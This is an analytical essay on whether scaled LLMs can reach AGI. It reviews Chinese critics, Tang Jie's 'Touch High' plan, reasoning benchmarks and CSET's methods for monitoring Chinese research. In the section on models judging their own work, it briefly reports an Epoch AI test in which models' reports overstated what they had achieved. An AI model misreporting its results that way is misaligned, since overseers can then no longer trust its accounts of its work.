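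According to the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a penalty of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the penalty to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the right token then rises from about 14% to 16%, which looks like a small gain for so much computing. Advocates reply that most tokens are easy, so the improvement comes mainly from the hard ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. Predicting that name well requires following the plot. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when.

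Reinforcement learning adds the ability to reason. Suppose a model tries the same maths problem 16 times, and a program gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. In the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the credit for each attempt is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here that is about +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this kind of training alone had raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71%. The model had also started to check its work and to back up when it got stuck, although the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

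This method relies on the earlier text prediction. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing, so it must already be good enough to succeed occasionally. The method also needs a way to check the answer.

Several Chinese developers discussed how far this could go at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought reinforcement learning was still in its early days because nobody had given it enough computing power. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said models were already beginning to learn by themselves. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he cites Cursor, a coding tool whose makers trained it on live user data every few hours. He thought the bottleneck was imagination, because people hadn't decided what a self-taught system should be able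 to do. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was less interested in sheer size. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports his view that scaling also requires "taste", and that Moonshot would work next on attention and reasoning in long tasks.

Models are also still getting better at predicting text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the penalty on a sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Hoffmann's formula predicts a slowdown, so OpenAI has probably improved its methods as well as added computing power.

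### Tang Jie, from the brain to "Touch High"

In 2019 Tang Jie paused his Tsinghua laboratory's work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between things, and moved everyone to large models. The lab had been strong in knowledge graphs, he recalled in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. By 2024 he was saying that scaling still had a long way to go but didn't guarantee AGI, and that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world". Hannas and colleagues also quote him as saying that a machine based on large models needn't work the way a brain does, although studying the brain might provide inspiration.

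At the January 2026 summit, he called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Going from 10 terabytes of training data to 30 or 100 still helped, he said, but a tiny improvement might not justify spending another one or two billion. He wanted developers to measure how much intelligence they gained for the resources they used. He also expected a paradigm shift that year, possibly from continual learning, memory or models that combine text with images and sound.

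Six months later he seemed to see less need for a new paradigm. In a letter to Zhipu's staff dated 11 July 2026, he announced the "Touch High" plan, a two-year push for AGI that puts research ahead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, in The Standard's translation. The plan's four parts are tasks that last for weeks or years, large teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. He defines AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. That is much more demanding than matching a person at most cognitive tasks.

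The letter names three problems that people once thought would need a new paradigm: memory, continual learning and self-judgement. Tang says they are gradually disappearing. Long prompts and document searches approximate memory, more frequent releases approximate continual learning, and the best models show the first signs of judging their own work.

These are reasonable substitutes, but they aren't quite the abilities he names. A company that releases a better model every two months is learning continually, but each copy of the model still has fixed parameters. Elsewhere in the letter he sets the goal of a new memory architecture that would let a model learn while it works, which he would hardly need if the problem were nearly solved. He also had investors to think about. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong that January, its value had risen tenfold since, and the first restricted shares had come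 onto the market three days before the letter. The day before the letter, the founder of the rival company MiniMax had promised to take no pay until AGI arrived, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, is a practical example of Tang's interest in efficiency. A standard transformer passes its data through each layer once. Zhipu's engineers took an existing model with 750 billion parameters and ran 28 of its layers twice, so that the second pass refines the result of the first. In a trial on a smaller model, this noticeably improved performance and added about 10% to the training cost, according to a November 2026 report on the Russian site iXBT. Zhipu compares GLM-5.4 with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. But the company is still pursuing larger models. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, according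 to the Hong Kong site etnet, relaying Reuters.

Tang's views have changed less than his slogans suggest, since he has consistently treated scale as necessary but not sufficient. In 2024 he looked to brains and bodies for what was missing, and now he looks mostly to longer tasks and self-training. He also wants to write human ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's value function as basic axioms, a proposal that sounds a lot like Zhu's.

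### What the critics predicted

Hannas and colleagues published their collection of Chinese criticisms in January 2025. Most of the remarks date from the two years before.

| Critic | Criticism |
|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, BIGAI | Enlarging existing models can't achieve AGI, because they have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning |
| Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University | They use too much data and computing, suffer from catastrophic forgetting, reason weakly, and don't know when or why they are wrong |
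| Li Wu, Beijing Normal University | Going from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions won't produce true intelligence |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | They compute inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world |
| Hannas and colleagues, CSET | They have no mechanism for reasoning or for telling facts from hallucinations, and attempts to add one don't solve the problem |

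Some of the strongest claims came from CSET itself, which wrote that there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge from next-word prediction. CSET accepted that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had improved, but said the model still lacked a core "reasoning engine". It thought LLMs might be good enough for cover letters, travel plans and school essays, where a person can judge the result.

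Criticism of LLMs in China extended well beyond AGI researchers. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes officials, economists and company heads who worried about hype and duplicated investment. He calls doubt about LLMs the prevailing consensus, based on a survey from March 2023. Fu notes that the survey came before China's first AI chatbot, so some of the experts may have changed their minds.

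The criticisms mix the claim that predicting text at ever larger scale won't produce AGI by itself with the stronger claim that no system built on a large model ever will. Li's remark about parameters supports only the first claim, but CSET's case for funding alternatives is much stronger if the second is true.

### Two papers from Zhu's institute

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) compares an LLM to a brain kept alive in a tank and fed false sensations by a computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such a brain could speak fluently without its words referring to real things. The paper mostly reviews other people's tests, but it adds a small demonstration in which two GPT-4 sessions talked to each other, starting with the line "It is hot today". They were soon thanking each other over and over. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that language without grounding becomes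 repetitive, but it may have more to do with GPT-4's training as a polite assistant.

The test results were better evidence. On the English section of China's college entrance exam, GPT-4 scored 93%, compared with 69% for the average person. On the fill-in mathematics questions, it scored only 16%, even after seeing worked examples, compared with 73% for the average person. In another example from the review, a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4 found the right function, *f*(*x*) = 1/*x*, but its proof was invalid. At one point it swapped the terms in an equation of the form *A* + *B* = 2 to get *B* + *A* = 2, and concluded that *A* equals *B*.

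The other paper, *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment testing whether LLMs follow rules or rely on the meanings of familiar words. The lead author is Xiaojuan Tang, not Tang Jie, and Zhu was a coauthor. The team generated ten family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts about sex and parenthood. They also gave the models rules, such as that the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt. In half of the experiment, the team replaced relations like "parent" with labels like "r1" and "r2", so that the logic stayed the same but knowing about families no longer helped.

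GPT-4 did much worse with the labels. The ranges in the table cover different ways of prompting it.

| Task | GPT-4, words | GPT-4, labels | Guessing | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: is this new fact true? | 79–91% | 68–71% | 50% | 100% |
| Induction: what is the rule? | 53–54% | 9% | 4% | 57% |
| Abduction: which facts and rule explain this? | 27–69% | 25–44% | – | 100% |

When the team kept the words but removed the rules, GPT-4 still got 90% of the deductions right, the same as with the rules, evidently because it had already learned what words such as "aunt" mean.

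This was a sound finding about the models of 2023. *Brain in a Vat* summarizes the result as performance falling close to random without meaningful words, which is true of the older ChatGPT, at 53–56% on deduction, but not of GPT-4. Relying on meaning also doesn't show that a system can't reason, since people rely on it too. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, most people fail to work out which cards would test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when the same puzzle is about checking who is old enough to drink.

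### Reasoning, mathematics and causes

Few tests depend less on familiar words than having software check a model's proofs. A proof in the language Lean is a series of formal steps, and the software rejects it if any step is false, however fluent the writing. If the proof settles an open problem, the model also can't have memorised the answer.

By the end of 2026 AI had produced several such proofs. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) gives a written proof, which the models found on 18 October, and a Lean version that followed a day later. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and the disproof also passed Lean's check. Sophie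 Huiberts (November 2026), an optimization researcher, calls the conjecture one of her field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and a formal version of the counterexample also passed checking.

These results refute the predictions about mathematics and logic. A system that proves theorems experts had failed to prove for decades is reasoning in any sense that matters for AGI, whether or not anyone can identify a reasoning engine inside it. Lean only checks proofs and doesn't find them, so it isn't that engine. Human work still mattered, but human mathematicians build on earlier research too. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) accepted another of OpenAI's proofs, about quantum Yang–Mills theory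 in physics, but said it lacked proper credit for the earlier research it rested on.

Zhu's criticism about causes is harder to test with theorems. Ma and colleagues used a toy from developmental psychology, a machine that lights up when a child puts a "blicket" on it. Children work out which objects are blickets by trying combinations, but the LLMs of the time did no better than chance at this task. Ma and colleagues called for tests that require a system to learn by interacting and that have little relevant material on the internet.

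ARC-AGI-3 comes close to what the critics asked for. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

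That is very fast progress on the kind of active learning that LLMs supposedly couldn't do. The standard score better reflects the model's own ability, since people did some of the work in the adapted setup. The games are also far simpler than a hospital or an economy, where many causes operate at once and nobody can start over. But the unqualified claim that LLMs lack causal reasoning is no longer tenable.

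### Hallucination and forgetting

Zheng's criticisms have held up better. Models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the January summit, thought they might never stop completely. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that large models can't prove their own correctness. But the theorem is about formal systems proving their own consistency, and it doesn't prevent a model or a person from answering "I don't know".

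OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that developers had been rewarding models for guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a model that always guesses will get the best score. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with nearly the same share of right answers. So training can teach a model a good deal about the limits of its knowledge. Hallucination has persisted, as CSET predicted, but attempts to reduce it have not been the dead ends that CSET described.

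Large models are inconsistent at judging their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right and found errors in some of the human solutions used to mark its answers. But when Epoch AI gave two other models a long research project that same month, the models' reports overstated what they had achieved. Zhipu's developers report that GLM-5.4 sometimes spends far too long checking and correcting itself.

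Forgetting is the most serious of Zheng's points. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 can learn the rules of a game as it plays, but what it learned is lost unless someone saves the experience as text or uses it in later training. Xiaojuan Tang and colleagues tested retraining on LLaMA-7B, a small open model. Teaching it a thousand new facts this way took about 41 minutes and worked imperfectly, whereas an ordinary database stored them all in 19 seconds and lost nothing. LLMs can look things up in such a database. This works well for facts but less well for skills, since a carpenter, for example, can't write down everything she has learned about wood.

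Lin complained in January that the memory in AI products amounted to "remembering past events", without the understanding an old friend has. Yao added that Chinese researchers prefer problems they know they can solve and tend to avoid continual learning. There has been no evidence since then that anyone has solved continual learning.

### Physical skill, data and cost

Zhang Yaqin's remark about the physical world is right so far about skill at handling objects, though a robot that runs on a large model would still be a system built on one. Models know a great deal of physics, as Astra's 49 answers show, but they are much worse at handling objects. The leading score on RoboChallenge early in 2026 was about 50%. Lin expected models to master many tasks on a screen within the year, but thought it would take another three to five years before agents and robots came together in an interesting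 way.

LLMs also still need far more text than people do to learn. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Qwen2.5, the ordinary model on which SpikingBrain is based, read 18 trillion tokens, or more than 100,000 times as much. Critics can fairly say that people must learn in some better way, though LLM developers can reply that a model learns thousands of subjects and has to do it only once. Data efficiency will matter more if text runs short, and Tang writes in his letter that high-quality human data is about to run out. He plans to replace it with data that models generate by competing against each other. In October 2026 he said AI would also have to learn from people how to solve complex problems, according to 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026).

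The total cost has risen much as the critics feared. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. But a single task can cost little. Astra's physics answers cost less than $3 each on average, for problems that would take a world expert up to a day. High costs may limit who can build AGI or how widely people can use it, but they don't show that large models can't reach AGI.

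### Research without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so LLMs are probably weaker at tasks where no computer can. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Epoch AI (October 2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't been exposed to, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method. The results could have been quite different on another task. The failure is still notable because a computer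 could score each attempt. Part of the difficulty seems to have been deciding which ideas were worth an expensive trial.

Mathematics is a partial exception to the chasm, since finding a proof can take originality even though checking it is mechanical. But mathematicians had already chosen the famous problems and agreed on what would count as a solution. Tang Jie's standard for AGI, a discovery like relativity, also requires seeing that there is a problem.

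In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by five points or more, so these results don't show that models are getting worse. But they also don't show the kind of improvement that models made in mathematics over the same months.

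### What would count against large models

Few developers still argue that predicting text is enough. They add reinforcement learning, tools, memory and teams of agents, and Zhipu is now changing the transformer. Li Wu's warning about parameters was therefore sensible, though nobody has tested it cleanly. The companies don't publish enough about their best models to show how much of their ability comes from text prediction and how much from later training.

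The critics' case against reaching AGI with systems built on large models has become weaker. It rested largely on the false premise that LLMs can't reason. Some of the critics' own remedies would also produce systems built on large models. Hannas and colleagues suggest that outside programs can correct weaknesses in areas such as basic arithmetic, and that a network of specialised systems would be more like the brain. Xiaojuan Tang and colleagues recommend connecting LLMs to external stores of knowledge.

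The proofs don't show that such systems will reach AGI, since a mathematician who couldn't learn a new job or choose a good research question would lack important parts of general intelligence. If an ability didn't improve over several generations of models, despite serious efforts to train it, that would be good evidence for the critics. In 2023 symbolic reasoning looked like such an ability. Research judgement and learning on the job are better candidates now, but developers have worked on them for much less time.

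## How the research is tracked, and what counting papers can show

Many of China's large models are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. Much of the other research is harder to inspect from abroad, and outsiders know about it mainly from papers, grants, job notices and speeches, often available only in Chinese. Analysts call the study of such material open-source monitoring, which is unrelated to open-source software.

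William Hannas was the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China before he joined CSET. Since 2020, he, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues have argued that public sources show a genuine Chinese effort to build general AI, and that the United States barely monitors it. China has run its own network for collecting foreign science since 1958. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues put the network's staff at 100,000 and wrote that it exceeded American efforts by two or three orders of magnitude. They also wrote that the Chinese script keeps most of the useful material hidden from foreign analysts. Machine translation has since lowered that barrier, but analysts still need to know what to look for.

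### An eight-step search

The team's most thorough attempt is the 2023 survey by CSET. Its authors describe their method as eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run them through journal databases and the internet.
3. Ask experts which results are relevant.
4. Use details of the chosen papers, such as authors and grant codes, to search again.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
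6. Ask experts to assess the content and quality of the papers.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge where the field is heading.

The first step matters most, because scientists don't agree on what counts as research towards AGI. The authors listed abilities that machines lacked and sorted them into twelve categories: emotion, applications involving a human (such as brain-computer interfaces), awareness, brain-inspired AI, embodiment, generative models, hardware, memory, pattern-recognition learning, perception, reinforcement learning and imagination, and "sensemaking", which includes reasoning and common sense. They wrote search terms for each category in both languages and checked the translations, because Chinese scientists may not use the literal translation of a term.

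The first searches found about 500 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. The team removed pure neuroscience and many papers on brain-computer interfaces. It kept ordinary machine-learning papers that aimed at a cognitive ability, citing Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. The team then looked for other work by the researchers behind the most interesting papers and found about 130 more, bringing the total after the cuts to 506. It also searched for leading scientists named in CSET's earlier reports, and looked through institutes' websites, grant codes and English-language conferences. The final collection had 850 papers.

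### Two papers and a scoring rule

A points system decided which papers were interesting enough for the team to follow up their authors. A paper earned two points if the study's expert judged it significant, and one point for each of four other criteria. Two imaginary papers show how it worked:

| Criterion | A spiking network that forgets less | A robot navigation program |
|---|---|---|
| The expert judges it significant | 2 | 0 |
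| Its journal ranks in the top half | 0 | 1 |
| It has national-level funding | 0 | 1 |
| Its citations are in the top half | 0 | 0 |
| Its downloads are in the top half | 1 | 0 |
| Total (3 needed) | 3: passes | 2: fails |

The expert's opinion strongly affected whether a paper passed. If each of the other four criteria were a coin toss, a paper the expert liked would need to meet only one of them and would pass 15 times out of 16, while a paper the expert didn't like would need to meet three and would pass 5 times out of 16. The real criteria aren't independent, since prominent journals attract more citations, but the expert's opinion would still usually decide the result.

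A paper that failed could stay in the collection, but the team didn't search for its authors' other work. They say they would have searched for everyone's if they had had the time. The rule still affected how the collection grew. Scientists with national grants and papers in prominent journals tend to work at famous institutions, so searching for their other work probably added more papers from those institutions.

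### What the survey found

The team found Chinese research in all twelve categories, plus 61 papers that discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors, but the team recorded only three or four per paper, usually the first, last and corresponding authors. This gave 1,760 different Chinese names. Ten people, including Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo, Zeng Yi and Zhang Tielin, had seven or more papers each.

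CSET takes the number of authors, 1,760, as a sign of widespread interest in general AI, but only 245 of them appear on more than one paper. The other 86% may include students, people who worked on one relevant project, and scientists with a lasting interest in the subject.

The authors came from 370 Chinese institutions. Sixty-six papers, or about 8%, had at least one author who listed an American affiliation, compared with 18 papers for Britain and 11 each for Australia and Singapore. UCLA was listed 28 times, because of Zhu's long career there. CSET concludes that foreign institutions support the research but don't drive it. That seems right about where the work is done, but affiliations don't show where scientists trained. In a survey for the team's 2020 study, 86% of the Chinese researchers who replied had studied or worked abroad.

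Institutions in Beijing dominate the list. Peking University had 153 papers, CASIA 152, Tsinghua 139, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104 and BIGAI 39. CSET adds these counts and reports that the five institutions account for 587 papers, "or 70 percent" of the collection.

This sum probably counts many papers more than once. The 370 institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 credits for 850 papers, or an average of 1.7 institutions per paper. The overlap is likely to be especially large in Beijing, because CASIA's graduate students usually also belong to the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), and BIGAI works closely with Peking University and Tsinghua. If 80 UCAS papers also listed CASIA, and 30 BIGAI papers also listed Peking University or Tsinghua, the five institutions would have 477 different papers, or 56% of the 850.

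In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues restated the old figure by saying that Beijing institutes were "on 70 percent of the papers". They also counted 57 appearances by Beijing institutions in a new collection of 24 papers, which shows that such totals can far exceed the number of papers. Beijing's lead is real, however. A later search for papers on embodied AI, which used only keywords rather than starting from known scientists, also put Tsinghua and Peking University first.

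### Four related studies

| Study | What the team collected | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI and brain science, 2020 | About 22,000 search results in Chinese, cut to sets that included 561 papers on brain-inspired AI; 352 of these fitted ten hard problems | Research on all ten problems, but no sign of an imminent breakthrough |
| General AI, 2022 | Descriptions of some 30 institutions and a prototype "watchboard" for following them | Work on machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces |
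| Criticism of LLMs, January 2025 | 78 papers, cut to 63 for relevance; an expert then chose 24 | Chinese research on many of the weaknesses of LLMs |
| Embodied AI, December 2025 | Papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with one of five terms in the title or abstract | Fast growth, with a peak in the second quarter of 2025 |

For their 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to nearly 850 Chinese scientists. Only 49 replied, and 74% of them thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI. Scientists who believed in brain-inspired AI may have been more willing to reply.

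An expert chose the 24 papers in the January 2025 study as examples of research on the problems of LLMs, so they can't show how many Chinese scientists doubt LLMs. Several are about improving LLMs rather than replacing them, including one on fine-tuning them more efficiently and another on adapting them to specialist fields.

### From a paper to an intention

CSET's two-page *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* uses bolder wording than the 2023 survey it summarizes. It says the surveyed papers validate the view that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Papers can't show that by themselves, which is why the team also reads government plans. The papers do establish that capable Chinese scientists openly work on many of the problems that a general AI would have to solve, and a hand-picked collection is enough to support that claim.

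The survey can't show how large the effort is. The team discarded thousands of papers on topics such as driverless cars and teaching, and they say the collection doesn't represent Chinese AI research in general. Their 2022 report gives some idea of the scale, crediting the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 1,316 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020 alone, whereas the survey contains 104 from that university over five years. The two figures come from different searches, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a meaningful share.

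There is also no American collection to compare with the Chinese one. American scientists also publish on memory, perception, robots and common sense, so the same search would surely find US papers in all twelve categories. China's 850 papers would look like a lot if that search found 200 US papers, but not if it found 2,000. A fair comparison would need the same search terms and databases for both countries, and expert reviewers who didn't know which country each paper came from.

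The categories also make it hard to tell what researchers intend. A method for learning from few examples might be a step towards AGI, or a way to spot faulty circuit boards when a factory has photographs of only a few such boards. The survey includes some of the more advanced papers on recognising faces, emotions and the way people walk, and CSET says these partly explain why pattern-recognition learning is such a large category. Zhang and colleagues' paper on a program for intelligence-test puzzles, one of the 24 papers from 2025, counts as much as a review article about hallucinations.

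The number of papers labeled as brain-inspired AI can grow faster than the research itself. In the 2020 study, the number of Chinese papers on the subject rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, when the government began to promote the field. Jennifer Wang, the neuroscientist who assessed the research for that study, found a core of scientists with a genuine interest in it. But she wrote that the more provincial institutes had happily taken the extra money and carried on with their existing work.

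The peak in embodied AI papers came just after the government's annual work report first named the field in March 2025. Research often takes longer than that to plan, carry out and write up, so part of the peak was probably older work under a newly popular name. Hannas and colleagues connect an earlier rise, in the first quarter of 2023, with new research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but their own timeline dates Beijing's humanoid robot centre to November 2023, months after the rise.

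Searches for 通用人工智能 may also count researchers who aren't trying to build a human-level mind. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, distinguishes China's "general AI" from AGI and associates it with goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. That distinction is too sharp for the many scientists who write "AGI" next to the Chinese term, but it may be right for some authors.

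### Checks that were partly built in

CSET reports that the ten most prolific authors had already turned up in its earlier internet research, and treats this as further support. It also found 17 of the 20 organisations it had previously linked to AGI in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each. But the team had searched for leading scientists by name and looked through the websites of Chinese AI institutes, so it was likely to find the same people and organisations again.

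Nobody outside the team can fully repeat the selection, because it rested on expert judgement. The team admits this and offers its spreadsheet and the 850 papers for inspection. Others can therefore question what the experts included, but not what they rejected. It would have helped if two experts had judged a sample separately and reported how often they agreed.

The authors argue that choosing papers by hand works better than an automatic search because no clear line separates advanced AI from routine AI. They are probably right that keywords alone would have brought in far more irrelevant papers. Their method suits a search for interesting work, and they present their main aim as checking whether Chinese scientists' claims are genuine. But the method becomes a problem when they or their readers treat the results as a measurement.

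### Missing names, theses and databases

English-language papers were, to the team's surprise, the hardest to process. The characters 朱松纯 almost certainly identify Zhu Songchun, but an English journal may print "Zhu, S.", which could be any of thousands of people. Even full names are ambiguous in English, because Chinese has some 7,000 common characters but only about 1,280 syllables, counting tones, which English journals omit. The team could not find the Chinese characters for 30% of the first authors in English-language publications. The count of 1,760 authors may therefore include some people twice and merge others who have similar names.

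The survey also lacks the full text of Chinese theses because Georgetown's library didn't subscribe to them. Their titles suggested that theses might contain a higher share of relevant work than journals.

The team relied heavily on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). For a time, even a subscription would not have given foreign readers access. In June 2022 China's internet regulator announced a security review of the database. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* connects the review with new laws on sending data abroad. According to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, the regulator's stated grounds included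 "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies.

On 1 April 2023, CNKI stopped foreign users from downloading four kinds of material, including theses, conference proceedings and patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Foreigners lost access to other Chinese platforms too. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), researchers said they had managed to carry on.

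Most of the material came back a year later. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*, a notice for the University of California's libraries, dates the full return of theses to April 2024. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which CNKI's foreign distributor later updated, lists theses and conference proceedings as restored but doesn't mention patents. The episode showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off a source that monitoring depends on, though it didn't cause the gaps in CSET's survey.

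### Secrecy and the missile gap

CSET warns that countries don't usually share strategic research, so even a complete database of published papers may be misleading about both the direction and the size of China's effort. But an analyst can't simply assume that a secret programme exists, because a lack of papers would then count as evidence for it.

CSET uses the "missile gap" to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later helped to show that it had only a handful. CSET argues that if China closes its journals, foreigners may act on false assumptions and provoke a response. They may also turn to spying, which would drive more research underground. CSET therefore wants China and the United States to keep their science visible, and it welcomes contact with Chinese scientists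 on safety.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because they had too little evidence and assumed the worst. People who monitor China could make the same mistake if they read a figure like "850 papers" without comparing it to anything. Satellites helped because they photographed the missiles themselves, and the closest equivalent in AI is to test the systems.

### The watchboard

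In 2022 Hannas and colleagues built a prototype of what they call a watchboard. It combines a database of people and institutions with automatic searches of papers, websites and news for 100 to 200 keywords. It alerts analysts when something relevant turns up. The draft list of warning signs includes larger budgets, more computing power, moves by known researchers, the "disappearance" of important scientists and more breeding of laboratory monkeys.

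The team describes one success and one failure from its early monitoring. The success was at Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an artificial-brain project until 2011. Seth Baum dropped the university from his worldwide survey of AGI projects in 2017. When CSET searched again in 2021, it found a new AI institute there, scientists who talked about the key to AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with Tencent. The team concluded that the university was returning to AGI research, although it hadn't found a "hot" programme. Some of the evidence was weak. Tencent works on many things besides AGI, so the joint papers need not be about AGI, and another item was a set of conference slides on the definition of AGI by the dean of humanities and colleagues.

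The tracking failed in Wuhan, where the team missed the launch of the city's computing centre and the announcement of its general AI platform in May 2021. A school at Wuhan University had ranked second in China for AI papers in 2020, an earlier sign of the city's importance. Another was a pair of large brain-mapping grants to scientists there, which the team had set aside as outliers. One was worth $10.2 million, about 87 times the average for grants in AI and brain science in 2018. The team asks what else it might have missed.

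Such signs are much easier to recognise afterwards. To test them properly, the team would have to publish its warnings in advance, then count the false alarms as well as the hits. Many of the signs, such as bigger budgets, faster chips and more AI safety research, would also set off alerts about the United States, Britain or France. They show that a country takes AI seriously, but not that it is getting close to AGI.

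### A national monitoring body

From the start, Hannas and colleagues have wanted the US government to take over this work. In 2020 they proposed a central body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence agencies. Two years later they suggested starting with a team of about eleven, most of them linguists, and offered to hand over their methods. They wrote that people in government agreed in principle, but that no intelligence agency was suited to run such a body and nobody wanted to pay for a new one. In 2023 they called for a partnership between the federal government, universities and policy institutes, and said that their survey was a "one-shot" effort and they were looking for a sponsor.

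They were still asking for such a body in December 2025, and by then they wanted America's allies to take part too. They said that a few analysts who could read Chinese, plus some goodwill visits, offered only a "fractional view". As of late 2026 the body apparently remains a proposal. The closest equivalent may be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but it evaluates finished models and doesn't survey Chinese science.

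The people proposing this body have an interest in it, since it would probably need staff like them. Still, a team of eleven would be cheap, and better monitoring could just as easily show that a Chinese programme was weaker than people feared. The body would be most useful if it had to compare countries and report evidence against its own warnings, which CSET's studies haven't done systematically.

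### Better things to measure

Computing power is a good indicator of progress on large models, because training the biggest ones takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan pointed to American data centres that use gigawatts of power and hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He said the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI were all that mattered. Computing power is a much weaker indicator of progress on the cognitive route. Zhu argues that a machine should learn from little data, so a breakthrough at BIGAI might not require an unusually large data centre.

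Budgets would be more informative than paper counts, especially if analysts could separate AGI research from medicine and industrial robots. The little information available suggests that the two can move in opposite directions. In incomplete records, the 2020 team found 31 national grants for brain-inspired AI in 2018, worth $2.5 million, and 19 in 2019, worth $2 million, while the number of papers rose from 89 to 112. Local governments often add money to such grants, so the real totals were higher. They may still have been small compared with the several hundred million dollars that people close to Zhu say he has received.

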